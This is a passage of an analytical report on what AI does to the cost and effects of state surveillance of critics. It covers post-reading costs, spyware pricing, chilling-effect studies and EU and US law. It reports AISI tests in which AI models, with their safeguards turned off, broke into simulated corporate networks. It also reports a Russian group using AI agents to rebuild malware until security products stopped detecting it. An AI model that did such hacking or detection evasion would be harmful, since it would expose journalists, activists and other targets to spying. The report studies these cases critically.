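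The opposing argument is that the subpoena would give OpenAI a list of the journalists, officials and former employees who talk to a watchdog, which is the kind of information a security service hopes to get from Dekker's phone records. The people on the list may never learn about the subpoena, so they can't object to it. A former employee who fears that OpenAI will find her name has a reason to stop talking, even if the watchdog eventually refuses to hand over the list. Small groups also have to pay lawyers to resist a subpoena.

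Both arguments are partly right, because the subpoenas combined different requests. Asking about money from Musk had a specific purpose, and OpenAI had some reason to ask Encode, which had filed a brief in his case. The link to the Midas Project was weaker. According to *OpenAI #15*, Kwon's reason for including it was that Johnston had supported Musk's opposition to the restructuring. *OpenAI #15* accepts that subpoenas are routine but argues that the scope of these was not.

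The demands for contacts went far beyond the funding question. Calvin's conversations with legislators about SB 53 could reveal who was working on a law that affected OpenAI, but most of those conversations would contain nothing about Musk's money. If Encode had complied, OpenAI would have learned whom its critics talk to in private, which could fairly be called surveillance. Because Encode refused, "attempted surveillance" is more accurate. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by asking each group for a sworn statement about funding from Musk or Meta, and seeking more only if it had evidence that the statement was false.

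## Estimating what it costs to watch a critic

Police could never have afforded to follow everyone who signed a petition against a data centre, so critics had some protection even where the law gave them none. AI may weaken that protection by making surveillance cheaper. The size of the effect depends on which costs fall and on whether money was what limited surveillance.

### Following a person

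Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated the hourly cost of each way of following a suspect. They were responding to *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which the authorities had attached a GPS device to a man's car and tracked it for 28 days. Five Supreme Court justices wrote that tracking someone for that long violated a reasonable expectation of privacy, the main test for whether the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches apply. Justice Samuel Alito observed that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", but he gave no figures, which Bankston and Soltani set out to supply.

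The estimates include only the costs that each investigation adds, such as wages, fuel and fees. An FBI agent cost about $50 an hour. Following someone secretly takes about five agents, so that one is in position whichever way the target turns. With a car for each agent, the total was $275 an hour. Two agents need an hour to fit a GPS device and another hour to remove it, and the device has a monthly fee of about $40.

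| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper, followed by one car | $105 | $70,760 |
| Fake phone mast, carried in one car | $105 | $70,560 |
| Phone company's location service, most expensive | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| GPS device | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone company's location service, cheapest | $0.04 | $30 |

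The phone companies' fees date from 2009, so the ratios between the methods are more useful now than the dollar amounts.

Bankston and Soltani drew a rule of thumb from these figures. If a new technique costs a tenth or less of what the previous one did, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Fourth Amendment should restrict it.

Their main reason is that high costs used to limit surveillance as a legal right would. When the court decided Jones, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use. Following that many people covertly would have taken 15,000 agents on duty at all times, more than the 13,785 it employed. They argue that if technology removes such a barrier, the law should replace it. They also think a judge can establish costs more reliably than public expectations, because few people know how common surveillance is. The rule also fits the court's earlier decisions.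 The court had allowed police to use beepers on public roads, and a beeper cut the cost of a covert pursuit by a little over half. A GPS device cut the remaining cost by a factor of nearly 300.

One objection is that the rule treats efficient policing as unconstitutional. Judge Richard Posner wrote in a 2007 GPS case that there is a tradeoff between security and privacy and "often it favors security" (quoted in Simmons 2013). Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome more efficient policing but not a radical increase in police power without new limits. Their reply seems fair, since officers with good evidence against a murder suspect could still get a warrant to track him.

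They admit that the tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It can also miss large cumulative drops in cost, because they compare each technique with the previous generation. Two successive sixfold drops would make surveillance 36 times cheaper without meeting the threshold.

Their figures also leave out the cost of reviewing the information once officers have it. That was a reasonable simplification for location data, but reviewing is most of the work when officers monitor social media posts.

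### Reading what people write

The same method can also estimate the cost of reading posts. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets. Claude may not have read every one, so the figures below estimate what reading them all would cost, not what the unit spent. The ministry in Ruth Dekker's case would have about as much to read if it collected 500 posts by each of 300 protesters.

A person who spends ten seconds on each post needs about 431 hours, or nearly 11 working weeks. At $20 an hour, that costs about $8,600.

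Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. At 100 tokens a post, the model reads 15.5 million tokens. If it writes another 50 about each post, enough for a location, a political leaning and a confidence rating, it produces 7.8 million more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model, one of the strongest, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, costs $0.15 and $0.60 outside peak hours, according to Yotta Labs (2026). Processing all the posts would therefore cost about $435 with Fable 5.2 and about $7 with DeepSeek.

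Those totals exclude the cost of checking the results. The table shows the cost if an officer earning $20 an hour spends one minute on each post the model flags.

| Who reads the posts first | No checking | Model flags 2% | Model flags 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $7 | $1,040 | $5,180 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $435 | $1,470 | $5,610 |
| A person | $8,620 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

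The amount of checking affects the cost most. Using the expensive model instead of the cheap one adds about $430, while raising the share of posts flagged from 2% to 10% adds more than $4,100. Each check takes six times as long as a person would have needed for the first reading, so the saving disappears once the model flags about one post in six.

To try other assumptions, a reader can use the formula

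cost = N × (m + f × t × w)

where N is the number of posts, m is the model's charge per post, f is the share it flags, t is the time each check takes and w is the wage. The charge per post is about 0.28 cents for Fable 5.2 and 0.0045 cents for DeepSeek.

Longer posts would add little to the cost. Doubling their length would add $124 with Fable 5.2. Having the model write 500 tokens of reasoning about each post before answering would add about $3,100 with Fable 5.2 but only $47 with DeepSeek. Anthropic's discounts for jobs submitted in bulk and for text that the model processes repeatedly could lower the cost.

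Without human checking, Fable 5.2 is about 20 times cheaper than a person and DeepSeek more than 1,200 times cheaper, so both would trigger legal protection under the tenfold rule. If officers check 2% of the posts, the models are only six to eight times cheaper and neither would trigger it, even though the model still reads everyone's posts. A court that extended the rule to reading should probably exclude the cost of checking from the comparison. Otherwise, an agency could avoid the rule by hiring a few more checkers.

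### What else an agency has to pay for

AI makes translation cheaper as well as reading. If the tweets had needed translating, a translator at $60 an hour would have cost about $25,900, while the cost of using the model would have stayed about the same. An operator who spoke no Arabic could use Claude to approach possible informants in Syria, which would once have required hiring an Arabic speaker.

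Language models also lower the cost of writing reports and software. Anthropic describes an Iran-linked user who already had a list of targets and used Claude to build and run a tool that added public information about each one. The tool profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Looking up the same facts one person at a time would have taken a researcher weeks.

AI doesn't give an agency access to data it couldn't otherwise get. The Malian consultant's platform needed call records from three mobile operators, which a state can obtain through its power over the companies. An agency without that power has to buy the data or break into the systems that hold it. An agency that buys a finished product also pays the vendor's price rather than the price of the tokens. The US government's contract for ImmigrationOS, for example, was worth $30 million.

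False alerts also cost money. In the earlier example, a scan wrongly flagged 998 accounts. Spending an hour on each would cost about $20,000 at the same wage.

Acting on the results can cost far more than producing them. The Iranian unit's analysis named 39 accounts. Covertly following 39 people for one day, with five cars each, would cost about $257,000 at Bankston and Soltani's prices. Tracking them through phone companies' location services would cost about $1,200 to $4,900, but that cheaper method predates language models. Arrests still require officers, cells and, in most countries, court time.

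Using Claude or ChatGPT for surveillance may increase an agency's risk of exposure, because it leaves a record with a company that may publish what it finds. The agency can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it then has to pay for the hardware and for somebody to maintain it.

### What hacking costs

Vendors often price spyware by the number of devices a customer can monitor at once. Citizen Lab's *Hooking Candiru* describes a leaked proposal that offered unlimited infection attempts for €16 million but allowed the customer to monitor only ten devices at a time. Another €1.5 million would add 15 devices and one more country. Google's *Buying Spying* describes an Intellexa offer that would let a customer monitor ten phones at a time for €8 million.

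In the Candiru proposal, the first ten places cost €1.6 million each and the next 15 only €100,000 each. Places can be reused, so a customer that monitored each target for a month could cover 120 people a year with ten places, at about €133,000 a person. Once a government has paid, adding a reporter may cost almost nothing if a place is free. These are old asking prices, and customers may have paid less, so the figures can't show whether AI has made spyware cheaper.

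The evidence about company networks is much better. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated versions of them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models got into the hardest of these in every completed run, although the designers hadn't deliberately left a way in. In April, AISI had reported the first successful attack by a model on a small, weakly defended network.

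In the new test, the model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details for its Windows systems. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems used for research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

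Some of the conditions helped the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but nobody was watching for intruders, and one set of Windows security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

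None of this shows what it would cost to hack Dekker's iPhone. Computers on a company network have to trust one another, so an attacker who finds one weakness can often use it to reach the next machine. An updated phone exposes much less to a remote attacker, who usually needs zero-day flaws, a way to deliver the attack to one particular phone, and spyware that stays hidden, none of which AISI's test measured.

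Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer, because in some of its tests models had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". A zero-click attack on an updated phone probably belongs near the top of that scale. The improvement on the hard challenges still suggests that AI could soon lower the cost of finding flaws, both for spyware vendors and for Apple and Google, so the effect on prices is difficult to predict.

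A low price per attempt can also mislead, because a cheaper model may need many more attempts to succeed, or may never succeed. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one of AISI's earlier network tests cost about $85 a run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the cheaper model succeeded once in 50 runs, each success would cost about $60, which is not much of a saving.

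AI already saves work in espionage. Anthropic describes a Russian group that used Claude in attacks on Ukrainian and other European targets. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents changed and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Spyware vendors have to do similar maintenance, so AI could plausibly lower their costs too. The group also had an attack for iPhones, but Anthropic doesn't say Claude found the flaws that attack used.

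The same group found a way to read WhatsApp conversations without infecting a phone, by linking people's accounts to browsers it controlled. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. A government that could do this to Dekker would not need a €16 million system to read her WhatsApp messages. She can check for it herself, because WhatsApp's settings list the devices linked to an account.

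### From lower costs to more critics under surveillance

The argument that cheaper surveillance means more critics watched has four premises:

1. AI lowers the cost of watching one more critic.
2. Cost was limiting how many critics agencies watched.
3. Agencies use the savings to watch more people.
4. The extra people include critics.

AI lowers the cost of reading posts, but how much an agency saves overall depends on how much it was spending on reading. Suppose an agency spends $1 million a year, or $10,000 on each of 100 critics. If $4,000 of that $10,000 pays for reading, translation and reports, and AI makes all of it free, the agency can watch about 167 critics. If those tasks account for $9,000, it can watch 1,000. If AI removes a share s of the cost per person, the same budget covers at most 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as many people. An office that only monitors social media could therefore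 watch many more people, but one that follows people by car could not.

Cost probably didn't limit surveillance of prominent critics. A security service that badly wants to identify Dekker's source will pay for five cars, and it could have read her articles without AI. Cost is more likely to have protected the 300 protesters, since few officials would approve 11 weeks of reading to find out what each of them thinks.

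The US student cases show how hard it is to tell whether AI would lead to more surveillance. Investigators had more than 5,000 names but wrote reports on only about 200 protesters. If they stopped for lack of time, a language model could have helped them write thousands more. But if they found nothing about the others that officials could use, writing reports faster would have made little difference.

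Agencies could use the savings to watch more people, cut staff, or do both. Anthropic's summary suggests that the Chinese religious affairs office did both, but the case study doesn't support that. An agency whose managers judge it by the number of reports it produces has a plausible motive to keep producing more, but that isn't evidence of what any particular agency did.

Sabin reports that Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing who governments target. Anthropic's cases support this, since in nearly all of them state-aligned operators went after communities that the same governments had pursued before, such as Tibetans, Falun Gong members and opponents of the Iranian government. The Iran-linked user with the profiling tool started from an existing list.

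But this pattern may partly reflect how Anthropic identifies operators. It linked accounts to the Chinese state in part because their targets matched the state's known priorities. A government that started watching an unfamiliar group, such as opponents of data centres, would be harder to recognise.

Klein's view is also compatible with a large increase in surveillance. As a hypothetical example, if a government that kept files on 50 Tibetan activists can now afford to keep 5,000, it is still targeting Tibetan activists, but 4,950 more people have files. The religious affairs case is consistent with this kind of expansion, since its targets ranged from cardinals to private citizens, including an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. The instructor is less likely than a cardinal to have been worth an analyst's time. But China's police watched ordinary citizens long before language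 models existed, so AI may not be the reason the instructor had a file.

The other reply to Klein is that low costs let poorer states monitor critics too, but states with low wages save the least by replacing human readers with AI. At $2 an hour, a person could read the 155,216 tweets for about $860, only twice what Fable 5.2 would cost. Cheaper models such as DeepSeek would save most of the $860, but this is a small sum even for a poor government.

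Poorer states probably gain more from using AI for work that needs scarce specialists. Mali's platform is the best example. If Mali would otherwise have needed a team of engineers instead of one consultant with Claude, AI may have made the project possible. But Mali might instead have bought a similar system from a foreign vendor, in which case AI changed the price and the supplier more than the number of people under surveillance.

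The argument is therefore most convincing for minor critics who post publicly and live under, or have fled, a government that already watches people like them. It is much less convincing for phone hacking, where the available prices are old and the best AI test involved a different kind of target. A direct test would compare how many people an agency watched before and after it adopted AI. Anthropic reports that the Iranian organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year, but gives no figure for the year before.

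## Measuring the effects on reporting and protest

A minor critic who learns or suspects that an agency has a file on her may stop posting even though nobody has arrested her. In Ruth Dekker's case, the ministry suspends one of her contacts, an official, and the others stop answering her calls. The suspension is direct harm, which authorities inflict on a person because of what they learned through surveillance. The unanswered calls are a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or association because they fear being watched.

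Researchers can count cases of direct harm, but a chilling effect consists of things that didn't happen, so they have to estimate what people would otherwise have said or done. Direct harm and chilling effects can each occur without the other. Secret surveillance can expose a source without frightening anyone, and a false rumour of surveillance can keep people away from a meeting.

### Counting direct harm

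Direct harm includes arrest, deportation, the exposure of sources and threats to relatives. Counting a case requires evidence that the harm happened and that surveillance contributed to it. The second is usually harder to show, since an arrest at a march, for example, may have nothing to do with surveillance. The trial record on the US visa revocations shows the connection by tracing names from the investigators' lists to the arrests.

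Well-documented cases rarely show how common an outcome is. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026) reports interviews with 13 Ugandan activists involved in the campaign against an oil pipeline, 11 of whom had been arrested or detained. The researchers deliberately recruited frontline protesters, so the 85% rate can't be generalized to all of the pipeline's opponents. Estimating the overall rate would require a list of everyone who had protested, or a random sample of them.

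Exposed sources are even harder to count. The US government recently asked a court to make the journalist Matthew Cole name his sources for a New York Times story about a botched military operation, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump administration targets yet another journalist’s sources*. The foundation's US Press Freedom Tracker, a database of incidents, can record public demands like this one, but it can include secret searches only after somebody discloses them. The foundation's *DOJ’s secret search of journalist’s accounts omitted press law* describes one such search, which covered months of Tim Burke's emails, messages and files.

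### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began reporting on documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney tested whether the news changed what people read. He chose 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as dirty bombs, and collected their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all.

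Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. A gap between the lines at the time of the disclosures suggests an immediate effect, and a change in slope suggests a lasting one. He did the same for other groups of articles.

| Articles | Immediate fall in views |
|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | 34% |
| The same, without the article on Hamas | 24% |
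| The 30 on terrorism most likely to worry readers | 26% |
| Domestic security agencies and related subjects | 19%, not statistically significant |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | Very small, not statistically significant |
| All of English Wikipedia, on all devices | 15% |

The comparison with articles on security agencies is the most useful, because they probably attract similar readers but give them less reason to worry. Traffic to the 30 terrorism articles fell by 7 percentage points more than traffic to the security agency articles. One month's traffic tends to resemble the last month's, and after Penney corrected for this, the falls were 25% for the terrorism articles and 7% for the security agency articles, a gap of 18 points. An effect of between 7 and 18 points therefore seems more defensible than the headline figure of over 30%.

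The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Excluding the Hamas article, monthly views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by 26,000. Including it, the change in trend was not statistically significant, because the article received 1.2 million views during the July 2014 war in Gaza, compared with about 72,000 in a normal month. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) adds that the data covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain a gradual decline but not a sudden one. But the security articles, which Penney counted the same way, showed no significant change in trend, so the move to phones probably isn't the whole explanation.

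The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have drawn people to articles about terrorism, and some of the immediate fall in June may have come from that interest fading. An earlier study by Marthews and Tucker found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell less after the disclosures, by about 5%.

### Experiments on reminders and names

An experiment separates the effect of surveillance from that of other events happening at the same time, because everyone in it has seen the same news. In Kazakhstan in November 2023, researchers randomly divided 5,025 survey participants into three groups. They reminded one group of government surveillance, assured another of privacy, and gave the third neither message. The reminder lowered the response rate on sensitive questions by about three percentage points, while the assurance had no effect.

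The three-point effect is small, but it reflects only what a reminder adds. People in the comparison group also live in Kazakhstan, and some may already have been too cautious to answer. The assurance may have failed because people didn't believe it. If so, governments may not be able to undo a chilling effect by promising restraint.

Surveillance may also affect some opinions more than others. The Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* describes an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff in which awareness of surveillance made people less willing to express minority political views online.

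The effect can be much larger when people know that others will see their names. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026) reports on an experiment by Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht in which 298 students voted under different rules. Attaching names to the votes raised abstention from 21.7% to 37.1% and reduced votes for the socially controversial position from 43.4% to 22.9%. The experiment didn't involve government surveillance, and the students risked at most other people's disapproval. It is still relevant to face recognition at protests, which also attaches names to political opinions.

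Another group of students could have their votes revealed only if enough other people agreed with them. They took part and chose the controversial position about as often as students who voted in private, although a third of them had their votes revealed. People seem to have been silenced mostly by the risk of being alone in taking a public position.

### What journalists, sources and protesters report

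Most of the recent work on the people at greatest risk consists of interviews. The largest project is by Gina Romero, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. For a report published in April 2026, she and the academics Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray collected testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states. All had been targets of some form of digital surveillance, according to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*.

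Romero (2026), in *Constant Digital Monitoring Is Quieting Public Voices Worldwide*, writes that whistleblowers and other sources are increasingly reluctant to speak to journalists and civil society groups. Groups also limit contact with one another so that nobody is harmed because of whom they know. Some pay salaries in cryptocurrency or travel to meetings they would once have held online. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report* adds that some groups describe their human rights work as neutral "aid" to avoid scrutiny.

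These precautions can weaken a group even if it keeps working. Romero (2026) explains in *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* that organisations spend scarce money on digital security, while their lower public profile makes them harder for donors to find. Some have deleted their websites and archives to protect staff. Romero also reports depression, burnout and trauma severe enough to make people give up human rights work.

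This is good evidence that such effects occur under very different governments. It can't show how common they are, because the study has fewer than two participants per state on average and no comparison group of similar people who weren't targets. Romero's claim to have concrete evidence of chilling effects is fair, but the wider conclusion that surveillance is a systemic threat to democracy also needs evidence about ordinary citizens.

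Romero argues that looking for a single cause and effect misses harm that builds up from many kinds of surveillance. She has a point, since a reporter who stops calling her contacts may be reacting to spyware, cameras and a colleague's arrest all at once. But an official deciding whether to ban one surveillance tool still needs to know how much difference that tool makes.

Earlier interviews provide similar evidence. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) covers Uganda and Zimbabwe, and *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'* (Stevens, Fussey and Murray, 2023) describes a variety of chilling effects in Zimbabwe. Fussey and Murray also worked on the UN study, so these papers aren't fully independent of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Silenced by Surveillance* draws on separate interviews with more than 80 exiles and diaspora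 members who believe their countries of origin targeted them.

More interviews won't solve the problems with self-reports. People may not know why they stopped doing something, and an activist may exaggerate the harm to get help or play it down to seem brave. Selection can also bias the results in either direction. Interviewing only targets makes the effects look more common than they are, but people who were frightened enough to quit are hard to find, so interviews may also undercount the effects.

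The wording of a survey question also affects the result. In Privacy International's 2022 survey of climate activists and environmental defenders, nearly 60% suspected that someone had put them under surveillance, but only a third said they feared or thought about surveillance in connection with their activism (Privacy International, 2026). Using the first figure to measure the chilling effect would probably overstate it.

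Sources are the hardest group to study, because a reporter can't interview people who never contacted her. Newsrooms could roughly measure the effect by counting the new sources who approach them each month, without keeping names. If the number fell for reporters covering one ministry after a publicised leak investigation there, but not for reporters covering other ministries, fear would be a likely explanation.

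### When surveillance doesn't silence people

Surveillance sometimes provokes the dissent it is meant to prevent. Hager and Krakowski (2022) studied secret police records from communist Poland and found that communities exposed to secret police officers were more likely to organise protests, though they committed less sabotage. Interviews and archives suggested that pervasive surveillance had made people angry. Pan and Siegel (2020) also found mixed effects after Saudi Arabia imprisoned well-known critics. The prisoners criticised the government less afterwards, but their Twitter followers criticised it more.

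One explanation is that surveillance works best against acts that depend on secrecy, such as sabotage, whereas protesters want to be noticed. The number of people taking part probably matters as well, as it did in the student vote. Safety in numbers may help explain the turnout at Budapest Pride despite Hungary's face recognition law, although nobody knows how many more people would have come without the law.

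If this explanation is right, surveillance is more likely to silence Dekker's source, who acts alone and would lose her job, than the 300 people protesting at the data centre. The explanation rests on a few studies of very different countries, and the Saudi study measured the effect of imprisonment rather than surveillance.

### Whether AI makes a difference

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) came closest to separating the effects of AI from those of surveillance in general. It compared unrest across China with local police purchases of face recognition. The data covered 9,267 instances of unrest and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China’s Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*.

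Police bought more face recognition after unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it could make the technology look like a cause of protests. One study therefore measured how much protest-friendly weather increased unrest in places with different amounts of police AI, since weather affects whether people protest but doesn't depend on what police buy.

The effect of the weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller where police had bought one standard deviation more face recognition. A similar increase in face recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by about half. Cameras alone didn't reduce unrest, which suggests that identifying people mattered more than filming them.

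The researchers also tested whether AI bought by government bodies other than the police had an effect, since places that buy a lot of technology might simply be better governed. They found no statistically significant effect. The estimate for police AI was about five times larger, but both estimates are uncertain. If the two are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight, so this check is helpful but not decisive.

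Other researchers used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from China and compared them with records of 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were densest. This association supports the earlier result but does not establish causation.

Neither result shows how many people stayed at home out of fear. Police can also use face recognition to find organisers and detain them before the next protest, which is a direct harm rather than an effect of fear. Both studies concern face recognition, so they provide little evidence about language models that read posts.

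An experiment could test the effect of language models. Suppose a council invites people to sign a petition about a data centre and add a comment under their own names. Researchers randomly tell each person one of four things, all of which the council then carries out:

| | Reads 1 comment in 100 | Reads every comment |
|---|---|---|
| **An official** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **A language model** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

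Comparing the rows shows whether people react to AI itself, and comparing the columns shows whether they react to the greater chance that a person or an AI will read their comment. If only the columns differ, AI matters mainly because it makes reading every comment affordable. The researchers should record who signs and how critical the comments are, instead of asking people what they would do.

Detecting a small difference between the rows would require a large sample. If half the people would normally sign, an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference would require about 8,700 participants, while the same chance of detecting a 15-point difference would require about 330.

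Such an experiment is ethical only where signing is safe, so its results might not apply to people who risk prison. To learn about those people, researchers could study places that already have cameras and add face recognition at different times. They would need the dates when police announced the system and switched it on, and monthly counts of protests and detentions. If protests fell after the announcement but before the system was running, people were probably afraid of it. If protests fell only after police began using it, and detentions rose, the police were probably stopping the organisers.

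## Testing whether a law restrains surveillance

A law that limits surveillance is a promise of restraint, like the assurance of privacy that had no effect in the Kazakh experiment. People can rely on such a law only if it would stop an official who wanted to break it.

### A checklist

1. Does the law cover the tool? A rule about hacking doesn't help someone whose location data an agency bought.
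2. Does an independent body approve each use beforehand? A judge counts, but the agency's own lawyer doesn't.
3. Does anyone tell the target afterwards? An agency may need to wait until an investigation ends, but people who never find out can't complain.
4. Can the target get the evidence and a remedy? A right to sue is worth little if the agency can keep its records secret.
5. How wide is the national security exception, and can a court reject an agency's claim that it applies?

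In *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, the American law professor Ferguson (2021) asks the harder question of whether the rule would hold under a government that meant to abuse it. He thinks trusting the police leaves them without outside control, while banning every new tool gives up some that are useful under heavy restrictions. Written policies and audits are better than trust, but he asks what a city council can do if police ignore them.

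A tool passes Ferguson's test only if several bodies can each stop its misuse. The legislature has to authorise it, the police have to publish rules and audits, and a judge has to approve its use against a person. Victims must be able to sue without facing the legal immunity that often protects officials. A panel of residents, chosen by lot like a jury and advised by experts, must be able to refuse the tool in their area. Independent tests must also show that the tool doesn't discriminate by race. Ferguson would put some material, such as private papers, off limits even with a warrant.

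A judge can't approve each face in advance when cameras record everyone, so one proposal would require police to get a warrant before searching the recordings. They could look for a bank robber's number plate, but they couldn't list everyone who drove to a demonstration.

Ferguson's checks would be slow, but he replies that the American founders created juries partly to make power hard to use. A more serious problem is that nearly all of the checks would come from ordinary legislation, which a government with a majority can repeal. Repeal would still be public, unlike most abuse of surveillance. A practical version of the test is to ask what a minister who wanted to misuse a power would have to change, and who would notice.

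The table applies the checklist to four sets of rules. The European Media Freedom Act has applied in full since August 2025, the AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, and President Biden signed the US order in March 2023.

| Rules | Tools covered | Independent approval first | Target told | Evidence and remedy | National security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Freedom Act | Spyware, and other surveillance aimed at journalists' sources | Yes, except in emergencies | Through data protection law, which allows delays | A right to go to court, with expert help | Disputed |
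| AI Act on live face recognition | Police scanning in public places | Yes, except in emergencies | No individual notice | Complaint to a regulator | Exempt if the system has no other use |
| US order on spyware | Commercial spyware used by federal agencies | No, the agency decides | No | None in the order | An agency head can grant a waiver |
| US purchases of location data | No federal law requires a warrant | No | No | Very little | No exception needed |

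### The EU's protection for journalists

Article 4 of the EU's Media Freedom Act restricts software "specially designed to exploit vulnerabilities" for covert surveillance. Pegasus and Graphite clearly fit that definition. NoviSpy, which Serbian authorities installed on phones in their possession, might not fit if it didn't exploit a flaw itself. But the Act also forbids governments to use any kind of surveillance on journalists to identify a source, which should cover bought location data.

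Both bans have exceptions. The government needs a legal basis, an overriding public interest and approval from a court or another independent authority, and the measure must be proportionate. To use spyware, it must also be investigating a serious crime. The crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years if it is on an EU list, or at least five years under national law if it is not. Spyware is still forbidden if an ordinary search or interception would be enough.

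If the ministry wanted to infect Ruth Dekker's phone, and the maximum sentence for leaking documents was two years in prison, the Act would forbid it. But national law sets the sentence, so a government with a majority could raise the maximum to five years. It would still have to persuade a judge that the hack was proportionate, so the protection depends heavily on whether the judges are independent.

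Kermer, a media freedom researcher, also warns that differing national definitions of serious crime could make protection uneven. He is more concerned about Article 4's final sentence, which preserves governments' responsibilities under the EU treaties. Those treaties leave national security to each state, so he fears the sentence restores an exception that negotiators had removed.

The European Commission planned to tell governments that national security doesn't justify unlimited use of spyware, according to heise online's *EU Commission*. The EU's top court took a similar position in 2020 on orders that make telecoms companies keep or hand over data. That ruling doesn't settle whether the same limits apply to spyware, because a government can infect a phone without ordering a company to do anything.

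Kermer also doubts that the Act covers a private firm hacking on a government's behalf. A court might well treat a hired firm as part of the state, but the European Parliament had proposed wording that removed the doubt.

The Act gives governments more freedom than some press groups wanted. ARTICLE 19's *Civil Society Joint Statement on the Use of Surveillance Spyware* (2024) asked governments not to use the spyware exception at all. *Can the EU implement its new press freedom law?* (Marques da Silva, 2025) reported that some governments were resisting the Act itself.

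### The EU's limits on face recognition and exports

Under the AI Act, police may scan faces live in public places only to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use, within 24 hours in an emergency. Going to a banned march isn't one of the listed crimes, so Hungary couldn't lawfully have scanned the crowd live at Budapest Pride to fine people for being there.

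The rules for searching footage afterwards are weaker. Police will generally need approval, but not for the first identification of a potential suspect if objective facts link that person to an offence. This exception could cover identifying someone from footage of a protest, which is the most likely use afterwards. If a government makes attending the protest a crime, a person's presence in the footage would provide the necessary link.

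These rules on later searches are among the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems. The Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*) also requires public bodies to assess how such a system would affect people's rights before they use it. But The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027.

The Good Lobby, a campaign group, warns that police could scan demonstrations by citing national security. The risk is real with an intelligence service that has its own cameras, but smaller with ordinary police, because the EU AI Act exempts only systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. A camera network also used to find thieves shouldn't qualify.

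EU export rules require companies to get a licence from a national government before selling certain surveillance products outside the bloc. The rules may protect a reporter in the buyer's country, but they don't protect Dekker if her own government is the customer. According to CPJ, press groups asked the Commission in autumn 2026 to close loopholes in the rules and stop exports to countries with a record of spying on journalists.

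### The US order on spyware

The 2023 order bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. It doesn't cover spyware the government makes itself, and it doesn't mention state or local police, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* points out.

The best test of the order so far is a $2 million contract that ICE signed with Paragon in 2024. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) reports that the Biden administration paused the contract to check whether it complied. The Trump administration revived it in August 2025, after an American investment firm bought Paragon, and closed it in January 2026. On 1 April, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, acknowledged approving the use of spyware against foreign terrorist groups and fentanyl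 traffickers. He didn't name the product but said the agency complied with the order.

EFF argues that the sale of Paragon let ICE get around the order. A change of owner could resolve concerns about foreign control, but not the concern about misuse by foreign governments, because the attacks on Italian journalists had already happened. ICE may have had a good answer to that concern as well, but the order doesn't require it to make the answer public. When NPR asked whether agents still had Paragon's tools, the Department of Homeland Security said it was "not going to confirm or deny" its capabilities, according to KETR (2026).

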